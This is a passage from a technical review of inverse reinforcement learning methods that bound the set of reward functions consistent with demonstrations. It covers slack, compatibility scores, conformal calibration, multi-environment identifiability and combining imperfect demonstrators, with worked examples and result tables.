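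AVRIL is overconfident because it leaves out uncertainty about long-run values, which is part of the reason many rewards are possible. When Bajgar and colleagues ran it on the nine-state world in 2024, its distributions for some states were much narrower than ValueWalk's, and it assigned extremely low probability to the true rewards of both the goal and the obstacle.

In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) try to keep the speed while avoiding the overconfidence. Their method, QVIRL, fits a joint normal distribution to the long-run values of all the actions, including the correlations between them. It then derives the distribution of rewards using the same equation as ValueWalk. The maximum of several normal variables isn't normal, so QVIRL replaces it with a normal variable that has approximately the same mean and variance.

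The test used 100 random grid worlds with 64 states each, and each method received five demonstrations of five steps. The test measured how often a state's true reward fell inside the interval to which the method assigned a 90% probability.

| Method | True rewards inside the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 88.8% |
| QVIRL | 90.1% |
| AVRIL | 52.1% |

AVRIL performed this poorly even though the researchers had used separate grid worlds to tune its most sensitive setting, which controls how tightly the rewards are tied to the long-run values. In a smaller test, raising this setting from 0.2 to 0.5 removed almost all the uncertainty, while lowering it to 0.1 roughly returned the prior.

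QVIRL's result is impressive, but the test conditions were favourable. The simulated rewards came from the same distribution as the prior, and the methods were given the demonstrator's β. Under these conditions, the 90% credible regions of an exact posterior contain the true reward 90% of the time on average by construction. The test therefore shows that QVIRL approximates the posterior well, but not that the posterior would be accurate for a real person, whose rewards and mistakes might not fit the model.

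Each interval also covers the reward of only one state. If 90% of the 64 true rewards fall inside their intervals, about six fall outside, so the intervals will rarely contain all 64 at once. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, containing all 64 rewards 90% of the time would require each interval to contain its own reward 99.8% of the time, which would make it nearly twice as wide.

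Intervals that wide depend on the tails of the distribution, where QVIRL seems to be weaker. Bajgar and colleagues used QVIRL and ValueWalk to choose one cautious policy each, then measured each policy's average return in the worst 10% of cases under ValueWalk's posterior. QVIRL's policy scored 49.7 and ValueWalk's scored 62.1, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the best possible one. The researchers suggest that QVIRL captures the tails less accurately than the mean. Some of the true posteriors in a nine-state example were skewed, which a normal distribution can't capture because it is symmetrical.

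QVIRL can also handle much larger inputs. It learned to play Pong and Space Invaders from observations of 28,224 pixel values each, and scored almost as well as a leading method that gives no measure of uncertainty (19.7 against 20.0 in Pong, and 701 against 740 in Space Invaders). But a high score doesn't show that the uncertainty is right, and the researchers compared QVIRL's posterior with MCMC samples only in grid worlds. QVIRL is meant for problems too large for MCMC, and there is still no evidence that its intervals contain the true reward as often as they should in those problems.

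### Testing rewards instead of sampling them

An observer who wants to know the set's full width can search directly for its extremes. The search requires a separation oracle, an algorithm that tests whether a point is in a convex set and, if it isn't, returns a linear inequality that the point violates and every member of the set satisfies.

Huang and colleagues build one by extending their membership test, in which a planner finds the best policy under a candidate w′. If w′ fails the test, the oracle returns the inequality

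w · (μ_E − μ′) + ε ≥ 0

where μ_E and μ′ are the feature expectations of the demonstrator and of that best policy, and ε is the slack. The observer only ever sees the constraints that some candidate has violated.

With the oracle, the ellipsoid method can find the highest value of any weighted sum x · w over the set in polynomial time. The observer starts with a ball that contains the whole set and tests its centre. If the oracle rejects the centre, the observer discards the half of the ball on the wrong side of the violated inequality. If the oracle accepts it, the observer discards the half where x · w is lower than at the centre. The observer then encloses what is left in the smallest ellipsoid that contains it and repeats the process. With a hundred features, getting within a thousandth of the initial range can take more than 100,000 planning runs by the standard bound, and Huang and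 colleagues acknowledge that the method requires a lot of computation in practice.

A simpler and often faster approach is to maximise x · w subject only to the inequalities found so far and submit the answer to the oracle. If the oracle rejects it, the observer adds the new inequality and tries again. Until the search finishes, the observer's set is too large, so any range they calculate is at least as wide as the real one, whereas a range calculated from samples is never wider and can be much narrower. Overestimating the range is safer for an observer who is trying not to exclude the true reward.

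At the guide's fork, x is the difference between the two paths' feature expectations, (4, −3). If the weights add up to 1, the two extremes of x · w are 0.5 and −0.67. They have opposite signs, so the observer knows that the better path depends on which reward in the set is the true one. If both had been positive, the shady path would have been better under every reward in the set, including the true one, which no number of samples can prove.

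In a large problem, the planner may fail to find the best policy. The oracle can then accept a reward that it should have rejected, which makes the set too large. But if the observer can calculate feature expectations accurately, the oracle won't reject a reward that it should have accepted, because it rejects a reward only after finding a policy that beats the demonstrator's by more than ε. The true reward therefore stays in the set even when the planner is imperfect.

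## Can the boundary of the set be loosened to keep the true reward inside?

If an observer knows how large the errors in the constraints can be, they can loosen each constraint by that amount to keep the true reward in the set. Doing so also lets in more wrong rewards.

The observer who measured the quiet at the third fork as 2.6 instead of 3 has a constraint that wrongly excludes the true reward. With weights that add up to 1, the true reward is (0.4, 0.6), and a slack of 0.04 would be enough to readmit it. But the observer doesn't know how far the true reward falls outside the constraint. If they know only that the measured difference in each feature could be off by up to 0.4, they need a slack of 0.4 to be sure of including it. Quiet could then be worth anything from 0.6 to 4 units of shade, when the correct range was 1 to 2.

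### How much slack is enough?

Suppose the observer knows the environment and has N recordings of the demonstrator, and each feature's discounted total lies between −1 and 1 in every recording. The observer averages these totals across recordings to estimate the demonstrator's feature expectations. If e is the vector of errors in those averages, the demonstrator's estimated return under a reward w is off by w · e. The true reward stays in the set if the slack is at least as large as this error.

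The worst case depends on how the observer fixed the scale of the weights. If w can have length up to 1, the worst reward points along the error, and w · e equals the length of e. Each feature adds its squared error to the squared length, so the length grows like √d. If the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, w · e can't exceed the largest error in any single feature. Large errors in an average are exponentially rare, so the largest of d errors grows only like √(log d).

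With probability at least 1 − δ, the following slack is enough for every possible reward at once:

- length at most 1: ε = √(d/N) · (1 + √(2 log(1/δ)))
- absolute weights adding up to at most 1: ε = √(2 log(2d/δ)/N)

The second formula applies Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average can stray, to each feature in turn. Here is what the formulas give for 1,000 recordings and δ = 5%:

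| Features | Slack, length at most 1 | Slack, absolute weights adding up to at most 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 1.09 | 0.13 |
| 400 | 2.18 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 10.9 | 0.16 |

Part of the large improvement in the last column comes only from a change of scale. A reward that spreads its weight evenly over 400 features has length 1/20 when its absolute weights add up to 1. Rescaling it to length 1 also multiplies the slack by 20, to 2.8, which is worse than 2.18. The slack does shrink when the demonstrator cares about few features. For a reward that depends equally on 4 of the 400, rescaling multiplies the slack by only 2, to 0.28.

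The slack also only has to protect the true reward, a single vector that is unlikely to point in the direction of the error. If the errors in different features are independent, the slack that protects one fixed reward of length 1 doesn't have to grow with d. But errors in features from the same recordings are often correlated. If a hundred features that matter equally all come out too low by the same amount, their errors add up, and the required slack again grows with √d.

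In the idealised model with random feature differences, the strict set almost never contains the true reward when there are 100 features, σ = 0.05 and a thousand constraints. This smaller slack, set at 0.2 on each constraint, keeps the true reward in the set more than 95% of the time. But the typical margin is only 0.1, so the loosened constraints rule out very little. An exact constraint excludes a given reward 30° from the true one with probability 1/6. A noisy constraint with a slack of 0.2 excludes it with probability about 1/2,300, so this wrong reward satisfies all thousand constraints about two-thirds of the time.

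### A linear programme with two kinds of slack

An observer who has only recordings must also estimate the transition probabilities. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turns this problem into a linear programme, which standard software can solve.

The programme looks for a reward r together with a number V(s) for each state, such that

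V(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] for every state s and action a

In each state, any V that satisfies this is at least as high as the best return achievable from there. If V's average over the starting states exceeds the demonstrator's return by no more than ε_g, the demonstrator is within ε_g of optimal. Every condition is linear in r and V, so the solutions form a convex region with flat sides.

The slack ε_g enlarges the set of rewards. A second slack, ε_x, allows for errors in the estimated transition probabilities, and it shrinks the set. With ε_x, a reward has to make the demonstrator nearly as good as every policy in a wider group, including some that aren't possible in the real environment.

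Kim and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the demonstrator is nearly optimal under every reward in the set. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the set contains the true reward, since a set containing only the zero reward would also satisfy it. To keep the true reward in the set, ε_g has to be large enough to offset the estimation errors and the effect of ε_x, and the theorem's guarantee weakens by the same amount. Even a large ε_g may not be enough, because the method assigns a reward of zero to any action that never appears in the recordings, and the true reward for a path the walker never took is unlikely to be exactly zero.

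The guarantee also depends on long recordings. It allows a shortfall of at least 2γᴴ, where H is the number of steps in each recording, plus terms that shrink as the number of recordings grows. With γ = 0.95 and 20 steps, as in the paper's experiments, 2γᴴ is 0.72 on a scale where returns run from −1 to 1.

Those experiments used random environments with 10 states and two actions, and measured how closely the best policy under the inferred reward matched the best policy under the true one. Cutting ε_g to a tenth improved the results. But the algorithm returned one reward from the set each time, so this is evidence that a tight set helps in choosing a reward, but it doesn't show that the set contained the true one.

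For human comparisons between pairs of trajectories, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with a large slack and reducing it until the set becomes trivial or empty. But when there are many features, a set built from false constraints often isn't empty even with no slack, so an observer who followed this advice could reduce the slack to zero and exclude the true reward.

### Scoring rewards instead of drawing a boundary

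Membership is all or nothing, so a reward that narrowly fails one constraint gets the same treatment as one that makes the demonstrator's behaviour look absurd. Lazzati and colleagues propose scoring each reward by how suboptimal it makes the demonstrator:

C(r) = J*(r) − J_E(r)

J*(r) is the best possible return under r, and J_E(r) is the demonstrator's return under r. C(r) is called the reward's (non)compatibility because a higher score means a worse fit. Rewards in the strict set score zero.

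Suppose a candidate reward weights shade at 0.6 and quiet at 0.4. Over the three forks, the walker collects 6.2 under this reward, and the best possible total is 6.4, so the reward scores 0.2. The strict set excludes it, along with a reward that weights only shade, which scores 2 because the walker collects 5 out of a possible 7.

An observer can turn the scores back into a set by accepting every reward that scores at most some threshold Δ. With exact information, this is the same set the observer would get by comparing whole policies with slack Δ. To build it, the observer has to estimate the scores, which doesn't require finding every exception in the demonstrator's behaviour, as estimating the boundary of the strict set can.

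Suppose the earlier walker, who takes the shady path at 999 of 1,000 forks, meets one of these forks at random. At each fork, the shady path has one more unit of shade than the sunny one, and the weight on shade lies between −1 and 1. An observer who misses the exception thinks the strict set contains every weight from 0 to 1, when it contains only 0. But missing the exception changes each reward's score by at most 0.001, because the walker has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of meeting that fork.

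Lazzati and colleagues prove that an algorithm that must estimate the set to any desired accuracy may need to observe the demonstrator in every state, even if the definition of the set allows for a suboptimal demonstrator. Their proof uses an example much like this walker. With a slack of 0.1, the set is every weight from −0.1 to 1 if there is no exception, and from about −0.1001 to 1 if there is one. The observer needs to find the exception only if the boundary must be right to within 0.0001. In this example, slack removes the sudden jump that made the strict set so hard to estimate.

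### How CATY-IRL works

The algorithm that Lazzati and colleagues built around the score is called CATY-IRL. It explores the environment once and can then test any number of rewards:

1. Explore the environment without a reward, and collect enough data to estimate the best possible return under any reward that might come up later.
2. Take a candidate reward and average its total over the demonstrator's recordings. This estimates J_E(r).
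3. Use the exploration data to plan for the candidate reward. This estimates J*(r).
4. Subtract the first estimate from the second, and accept the reward if the result is below the threshold.

If each estimate is within ε/2 of its true value, the estimated score is within ε of the real score. The theorem guarantees this accuracy for all candidate rewards at once with probability at least 1 − δ. When the demonstrator is optimal, the true reward has a real score of zero. An observer who accepts every reward with an estimated score of at most ε will therefore, with at least that probability, accept the true reward and no reward with a real score above 2ε. If the demonstrator may fall short of optimal by up to U, the observer adds U to the threshold.

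In linear MDPs, the number of recordings of the demonstrator that this takes is at most of order

H³d log(1/δ)/ε²

ignoring logarithmic factors, where H is now the number of stages in the task. The number of states doesn't appear because a linear reward's return depends only on the average of each feature at each stage. That makes Hd averages, whether the environment has ten thousand states or ten billion. The exploration bound is also free of the number of states. It is the same as the bound for estimating the strict set when the observer already knows the demonstrator's whole policy, but CATY-IRL doesn't need to know the policy.

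With a fixed list of candidates, the number of recordings doesn't depend on the number of features either. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, the argument in the proof gives

N ≥ (2H²/ε²) log(4M/δ)

for M candidates. With 20 stages, ε = 1 and δ = 1%, a thousand candidates need about 10,300 recordings and a million need about 15,800. Testing a million candidates is of little use with a hundred features, though, if none of them is close to the true reward.

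A low score also doesn't mean that a reward is safe to act on. In the example of the person who eats a muffin, a candidate reward that values the muffin at 0.99, the cake at 1 and the soup at 0 scores only 0.01, but anyone who acted on it would serve cake, which the person may dislike. Swapping the values of the cake and the soup gives the same score. As with slack, the observer has to fix the scale of the rewards, or almost any reward could pass if it were scaled down enough.

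If the observer can't explore, actions missing from the recordings leave both the score and the strict set uncertain. Lazzati and colleagues therefore compute the best and worst scores each reward could have given the data. Accepting rewards on their best score is safer for keeping the true reward in the set, but it also admits every reward that would be acceptable under some possibility the data don't rule out. Their algorithm for this case covers only problems with a manageable number of states, and they leave large linear problems to future work.

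### Lowering a reward's probability instead of excluding it

A noisy-choice likelihood, like the one in Bayesian IRL, has no boundary to loosen, because a surprising choice makes a reward less probable without ruling it out.

Suppose the walker comes to the third fork on ten mornings, takes the better path on the first nine, and is distracted on the tenth. The better path is worth one unit more under the true weights, so a Boltzmann-rational walker with β = 1 would take it 73% of the time. The table compares the true reward with two others, starting from equal probabilities:

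| Weights on shade and quiet | In the strict set after nine choices? | After ten? | Probability relative to the true reward after nine choices | After ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 (true) | Yes | No | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 and 2.5 | Yes | Yes | 1/30 | 1/16 |
| 3 and 2 | No | No | 1/8,100 | 1/3,000 |

The single wrong choice removes the true reward from the strict set and leaves only rewards with equal weights on shade and quiet. Under the likelihood, the true reward is still 16 times as probable as equal weights.

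This robustness depends on β. If the observer assumes β = 10, a mistake at this fork is extremely unlikely under the true reward, so equal weights become about 21 times as probable as the true ones. As β increases further, the likelihood behaves more like the strict set. If the observer assumes β = 0.1, the true reward is only 1.5 times as probable as equal weights and 2.2 times as probable as weights of 3 and 2. Like a larger slack, a lower β protects the true reward from mistakes but leaves more ambiguity.

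An observer who wants a set still has to exclude the least probable rewards, and these may include the true reward if the demonstrator keeps making the same mistake.

When demonstrators don't make mistakes, the likelihood can be the worse choice. Kim and colleagues simulated evaluators whose comparisons followed a "greedy" model instead of the noisy one that the likelihood assumes. Their linear programme's error fell quickly as they added comparisons, while a likelihood-based method's error fell more slowly. People are rarely so consistent, and the researchers note that evaluators sometimes give conflicting answers.

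### Calibrating the set on new decisions

Slack and likelihoods both require guessing how large the demonstrator's errors are. Lin, Delage and Chan (2024), in *Conformal Inverse Optimization*, use held-out decisions to choose the size of the set. Inverse optimisation infers the weights in an optimisation problem, such as finding the cheapest route, from the solutions that people choose. In the paper's model, each person acts on their own noisy perception of the same true weights.

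The method first estimates a single weight vector from part of the data. For each remaining decision, it records the angle between this estimate and the closest vector that would make the decision optimal. The angle is zero if the estimate already explains the decision. The set contains every direction within some angle α of the estimate. For example, to reach 90% coverage with 99 held-out decisions, the method sorts the 99 angles and uses the 90th smallest as α.

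The theorem guarantees that, with at least the chosen probability, the set contains some weight vector that makes the next person's decision optimal. It assumes that the held-out decisions and the next one are independent draws from the same distribution, but it doesn't require a good initial estimate or a model of how perceptions vary. The probability is an average over possible held-out samples, so the coverage of one particular set can be lower. A second bound limits this difference to about 10 percentage points with 10,000 held-out decisions, but the bound is very loose with 200, where it allows a difference of 53 points.

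It is much easier for the set to explain the next decision than to contain the true reward. Suppose we estimate that the walker values quiet 1.1 times as much as shade. This estimate explains all the walker's correct choices at the three forks, so every angle is zero and the set shrinks to the estimate itself. The set will explain every future choice at those forks, but it doesn't contain the true ratio of 1.5.

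With many features, a set can explain most new choices and still be far from containing the true reward. In the idealised model with 100 features, if the estimate is at right angles to the true reward, it predicts choices between two options no better than chance. But a small change to the estimate is usually enough to correct a wrong prediction, because the estimate rates the two options almost equally in most choices. For 95% of new choices, some reward within about 9.5° of the estimate would therefore explain the choice, even though the true reward is 90° away. Decisions with more alternatives, such as routes through a city, would require a wider set because they are harder to explain.

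The weights that explain people's choices may also differ from the true ones. Drivers may avoid a route because they overestimate its traffic, so the reward they pursue depends on perceived travel time, while the ground truth is the actual travel time. If most drivers share the same misperception, the method calibrates the set to it. Lin and colleagues assume a limit on the distance between the average perception and the ground truth, and their bounds on the quality of the resulting decisions get worse as that distance grows.

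They tested the method on 1,000 simulated people solving one of two problems: finding the shortest path through a network, or choosing which items to pack within a budget. For each new problem, the method recommended the decision with the best worst case over the set. They compared its cost with that of decisions based on a single estimate, using both the ground-truth weights and the weights that people perceived. The table gives the reduction in excess cost, meaning the cost above that of the best decision:

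| Problem | Number of weights | Reduction under the ground truth | Reduction under people's perceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 120 | 20.1–30.4% | 15.0–23.2% |
| Packing | 10 | 40.3–57.0% | 13.5–20.1% |

With 50 held-out decisions, the sets always reached the target coverage but tended to exceed it. With 100 or 200, coverage was closer to the target. With only 160 decisions to divide between estimation and calibration, the method did not help. These tests measured how often the set explained a new decision, not how often it contained the ground truth. Most of the improvement in cost came from raising the target coverage from 0 to 50%. Beyond that, performance levelled off or got slightly worse, so a set could improve decisions even when it failed to explain almost half of them.

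## Which further observations narrow the set?

Watching a demonstrator for longer in the same environment narrows the consistent set only up to a point, because some changes to a reward never affect what the demonstrator does there. To narrow it further, an observer can use other environments, other demonstrators, other kinds of feedback or direct questions.

### What one environment can't reveal

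*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) catalogues the changes to a reward function that leave behaviour the same, including three discussed earlier: rescaling, potential shaping (adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for each move), and shifting reward between an action's possible outcomes. Observing a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator narrows the set more than observing an optimal one, because the frequency of each mistake shows how much reward it loses. But even an observer who knows β can't detect potential shaping or shifts between outcomes.

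This can matter in a new environment, but not to an observer who only wants to reproduce the behaviour in the same one. Suppose a walker in a park is at either a lake or a café, and at each step can stay or go to the other place. The discount factor is 0.5, and Φ is 0 at the lake and 4 at the café. In a second park, a fallen tree blocks the path half the time, and the walker then stays put.

| Action | Harmless addition in the first park | Harmless addition in the second park |
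|---|---|---|
| Stay at the lake | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the café | +2 | +1 |
| Stay at the café | −2 | −2 |
| Go to the lake | −4 | −3 |

An observer who records one reward for each place and action could apply the first column of additions to the second park. The observer would then overvalue going to the café by one unit and undervalue leaving it by one unit.

Attaching the reward to the completed move instead of the attempt would solve this problem, because potential shaping is then harmless in any environment with the same discount factor. But reward could then also be shifted between outcomes without affecting the observed behaviour. If an action leads to sun or rain with equal probability, adding 100 to the reward for sun and subtracting 100 from the reward for rain leaves the action's expected reward unchanged. If the probability of sun rises to 60%, the same change adds 20 to the expected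 reward. Any number could replace 100, so the observer can learn very little from the old behaviour about the action's value in the new environment.

A weighted sum of a few features can't reproduce most of these changes, but choices in one environment can still leave a linear reward undetermined. If every path in a park has the same amount of litter, the walker's choices are consistent with any weight on litter. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a general version in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. If a second environment has feature differences in a direction that the first lacks, some wrong reward fits all the feedback anyone could give in the first environment but not in the second. They construct this reward by adding to the true weights a vector that is at right angles to every feature difference in the first environment and large enough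 to reverse a preference in the second.

An environment that varies every feature still usually leaves a cone with some width, because a finite environment gives only a finite number of inequalities. Larian and colleagues computed this cone for 200 grid worlds, each with six cells and two features. They used every optimal demonstration in each layout, but some layouts confined the reward to a thin wedge while others left a much larger region.

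### Choosing the environments

The fallen tree misleads an observer who has never seen the walker in the second park, but it helps one who has. For a demonstrator who maximises reward plus an entropy bonus with a weight of 1, the probability of each action determines the reward except for an unknown function V of the state:

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

Each environment has its own V, but the reward must be the same in both. Any change that both environments leave open therefore has to satisfy

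v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] = v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)] for every state s and action a

where v₁ and v₂ are the changes in V. At the lake and the café, the equations for staying put give v₁ = v₂. The equations for going then require both places to have the same value, so the only remaining freedom is to add a constant to every reward, which doesn't affect the ranking of policies here.

Cao and colleagues showed that two environments or two discount factors can be enough to identify the reward in this way. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the equations into an exact test. With S states, the equations have 2S unknowns, and the observer can identify the reward up to a constant exactly when the matrix of coefficients has rank 2S − 1. The matrix depends only on the transition probabilities and discount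 factors, so the observer can run the test before collecting any behaviour. A second demonstrator with the same reward, environment and discount factor does not narrow the set of consistent rewards.

This result depends on knowing the probability of every action, including rare mistakes. The choices of a demonstrator who is always optimal give only inequalities on the rewards, so the observer has to narrow the set step by step. The walker's choices at the three forks in the park showed that a unit of quiet is worth between 1 and 2 units of shade. The walker would take the quiet path at the guide's fork, which raises the lower limit to 4/3. If the observer then offers a choice between 5 units of shade and 3 of quiet, the walker takes the shade, which lowers the upper limit to 5/3 and leaves a range a third as wide as it was before these two chosen forks.

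Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an observer who can choose the environment's transition probabilities. They show that a logarithmic number of experiments is then enough to recover the reward up to a constant and a choice of scale, which behaviour cannot determine. For example, suppose the observer already knows the best and worst states, and gives them rewards of 1 and 0. In every other state, the agent can stay forever or take a lottery that leads permanently to the best state with probability p and to the worst otherwise. The agent takes the lottery if p is higher than the state's reward. Each state can have its own p, so a single experiment halves the uncertainty about every state's reward, and ten experiments reduce it about a thousandfold.

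Few observers can redesign the world like this. A hundred features have 99 ratios, so ten halvings of each would take 990 ordinary forks, which test one ratio each. Each new fork in the halving method also offers options that are closer in value under the true reward, and mistakes are most likely when the options are close. Amin and Singh also consider an observer who has to choose from a fixed list of environments. Picking the most informative one each time is then within logarithmic factors of the best possible strategy.

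An observer may not need to identify the reward. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) consider a machine that acts for a person in a series of tasks and receives a demonstration whenever its behaviour is worse than the person's by more than ε. Even if someone else chooses the tasks, their algorithm needs at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) corrections, where d is the number of unknown reward weights. If litter never varies between the options, the machine never learns the weight on litter, but not knowing it causes no mistakes. The bound doesn't limit when mistakes happen, so a machine that has gone a long time without a correction can still fail in the first park where the options differ in litter.

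### Choosing what to show

Brown and Niekum study a teacher who already knows the reward and wants to convey it with as few demonstrations as possible. Their algorithm lists the half-space constraints implied by the full optimal policy and removes the redundant ones. It then repeatedly picks the demonstration that adds the most missing constraints. In the park, the teacher would show the first and third forks and skip the second. This is a set-cover problem, so the greedy method can use more demonstrations than necessary. With 1,000 constraints, it uses at most about eight times as many.

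Larian and colleagues extend this to several environments and four kinds of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons of two trajectories, corrections to a trajectory, and emergency stops. If the person makes no errors, all four become half-space constraints. An emergency stop, for example, implies that staying in the current state is at least as good as what the robot was about to do.

With unlimited feedback in one environment, comparisons leave the smallest set. A demonstration shows only that the best trajectory beats the others from the same starting point, while comparisons can also rank two bad trajectories or two with different starting points. (The proof assumes that at least one of these extra rankings isn't already implied.)

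With few queries, demonstrations narrow the set more than comparisons do. In a small grid world with two features, demonstrations left the smallest set at every budget from 1 to 20 queries, and comparisons came close only at about 15. But a demonstration counts as one query even though it supplies a constraint for every rejected action, while a comparison supplies only one constraint. The advantage of demonstrations therefore depends on how much effort each query takes, and a person might find it easier to compare several pairs of trajectories than to demonstrate one well.

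The algorithm for several environments first picks environments that together make all the constraints available, then picks feedback within them. Larian and colleagues tested it on 6-by-6 grid worlds and on worlds with lava, where the reward had four features. Each test used 50 environments with the same reward and held back ten. They compared the algorithm with choosing the same amount of feedback at random and averaged the results over ten repetitions.

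In the grid worlds, rewards learned from chosen feedback had no regret in the held-out environments for any of the four feedback types, while rewards learned from random feedback had substantial regret. Regret was also close to zero in the lava worlds. An exception appears in a map of one set of 50 lava worlds, where regret averaged 0.188 after emergency stops and 0.000 after each of the other types. The algorithm needed an average of 12 lava environments with emergency stops and 5.5 with demonstrations.

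These regret figures are better evidence than the paper's two measures of the remaining ambiguity, volume and coverage. The researchers computed the set's volume only for two features, and volume is a poor guide to the set's width when there are many. Coverage is the fraction of all possible constraints that the feedback supplies. Chosen feedback always reached full coverage, but the algorithm runs until it does. Random feedback covered only a small fraction, but many of the missing constraints may have been redundant, like the second fork in the park. The teacher also has to know the true reward, so the experiments show how little feedback could be enough, but not how an observer who doesn't know the reward would find that feedback.

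### Combining demonstrators who all make mistakes

Demonstrators can also narrow the set together when none of them is optimal. Poiani and colleagues had shown in 2024 that data from suboptimal demonstrators can shrink the set further when the observer also has an optimal one. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do without the optimal one. They give each demonstrator k a declared level ε_k, an upper limit on how far that demonstrator falls short of the best policy. A reward r stays in the set if, for every demonstrator,

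(best average reward under r) − (demonstrator k's average reward under r) ≤ ε_k

The average gives earlier steps more weight, according to the discount factor. Rewards can't be negative and must add up to 1 over all states and actions, so every shortfall is between 0 and 1. The allowed shortfall is the slack of the earlier methods, set separately for each demonstrator. Every constraint is linear, as in the linear programme for a single demonstrator, and the final set is the intersection of the demonstrators' individual sets.

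For example, suppose a fork has a right path with reward 1 and a wrong path with reward 0. A careful walker takes the right path 90% of the time, so their average reward is 0.1 below the maximum. If the observer declares 0.1 as the largest possible shortfall, the right path's advantage over the wrong one can be anything from −0.11 to 1, so the observer can rule out most of the rewards that favour the wrong path after watching one imperfect walker.

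The theory assumes that the declared levels don't exclude any reward in the target set, which is a chosen set of rewards under which the ideal demonstrator's policy is optimal. If the true reward is in the target set, this consistency assumption keeps it in the intersection. The theorems are about how much else remains in the intersection.

A new demonstrator strictly shrinks the set exactly when some reward still in it would make them worse than their declared level. Kim and colleagues also give a condition that is easier to check. Let n be the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, and α the share of time the new demonstrator spends on other pairs. The set shrinks if

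ε < α/n

where ε is the new demonstrator's declared level. To prove this, they use a reward that is 1/n on every visited pair and zero elsewhere. All the earlier demonstrators are optimal under it, but the new one loses α/n, so a lower declared level excludes it. The condition is very strict. If earlier demonstrators visited 200 pairs and the new one spends 10% of their time on others, ε must be below 0.0005. A newcomer who doesn't meet the condition may still shrink the set.

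Two further theorems limit how badly the ideal demonstrator can do under any reward left in the set. This worst case is called the gap. According to one theorem, the gap is at most

‖d − d*‖₁ + ε

where d* is the share of time the ideal demonstrator spends on each pair, d is the same for any weighted average of the real demonstrators, and ε is the average of their declared levels with the same weights. The first term adds up the differences in time over all pairs. If one demonstrator spends 5% of their time on the wrong pairs and has a declared level of 0.05, the gap is at most 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15.

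The other theorem doesn't need any real demonstrator to be close to ideal. A reward counts as wrong if the ideal demonstrator falls short of the best policy by more than δ under it. For each wrong reward, the theorem requires a second reward under which the ideal demonstrator is optimal and some real demonstrator falls short by at least ε − δ, where ε is the declared level. The ideal demonstrator's lead over that real demonstrator must also be larger under the wrong reward than under the second one. If ε is 0.3 and δ is 0.05, the lead is at least 0.25 under the second reward, so it is more than 0.25 under the wrong one. The ideal demonstrator trails the best policy by more than 0.05 under the wrong reward, so the real demonstrator falls short by more than 0.3 and the constraint excludes that reward. If these conditions hold for every wrong reward, the gap is at most δ.

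Kim and colleagues describe this as a requirement for sufficient coverage, but coverage can be insufficient even when the demonstrators between them show every right action. Suppose two forks are equally common, and each of two walkers chooses correctly at a different fork and wrongly at the other. If each right path is worth 0.5 and each wrong path nothing, both walkers fall 0.25 short of the best expected reward. If we swap the rewards so that the wrong paths are worth 0.5, both walkers still fall short by 0.25. The set therefore includes both the true reward and its opposite.

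Perfect recovery also needs at least one declared level to be zero. A constant reward makes every policy equally good, so it is always in the set. If all the declared levels are positive, the set also includes nearly constant rewards, some of which slightly favour the wrong path. That is why the careful walker's range extends to −0.11.

Kim and colleagues tested the method in 20-by-20 grid worlds with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that work as shortcuts. In one version, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each knew a single, different portal. Every demonstrator supplied 100 trajectories of 40 steps. The comparison method was maximum-entropy IRL, which fits a single reward to everyone's behaviour. The table shows how far the truly optimal policy fell short under the reward each method chose, averaged over 20 maps:

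| Demonstrators | Number | Shortfall, intersected sets | Shortfall, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly knowledgeable | 1 | 0.428 | 0.594 |
| Increasingly knowledgeable | 20 | 0.002 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| One portal each | 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |

The result for demonstrators with one portal each is more striking because none of them was close to optimal. But they all knew how to walk to the goal without the portals, which may be why they avoided the problem of the two half-right walkers. The figures are for one reward that the method picked from the set, so they don't show that the worst reward in the set was as good.

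The second experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to score answers to arithmetic problems. Each problem took one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Five simulated demonstrators each knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The researchers then checked how often the trained model scored the correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name. Random scoring would succeed half the time. The success rate rose from 63.7% with one demonstrator to 75.2% with five, while maximum entropy averaged 32.3%.

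Maximum entropy does so badly here because it learns to reward "unknown", the most common tool name in the demonstrations. But the new method also had a baseline answer in which every tool name was "unknown", and its objective rewards differences from that baseline. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the benefit of intersecting sets.

### When one declared level is too low

The observer needs the declared levels, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these may be unknown. In both experiments, they used 0.1 for every demonstrator and didn't test a level that was too low. To see what can happen when a level is too low, suppose a careless walker, who takes the right path at the fork only 30% of the time, joins the careful one. The careless walker's actual shortfall is 0.7.

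| Careless walker's declared level | Possible advantage of the right path |
|---|---|
| 0.7 (correct) | −0.11 to 1 |
| 0.1 | −0.11 to 0.14 |
| 0 | Exactly 0 |

With the correct level, the careless walker's choices don't narrow the set. With a level of 0.1, the set shrinks to less than a quarter of its width and excludes the true advantage of 1. The observer gets no warning, because the set always contains the constant reward and so is never empty. For an observer who doesn't know the levels, Kim and colleagues suggest lowering them gradually while monitoring performance and constraint violations, but checking for violations can't reveal the error at this fork.

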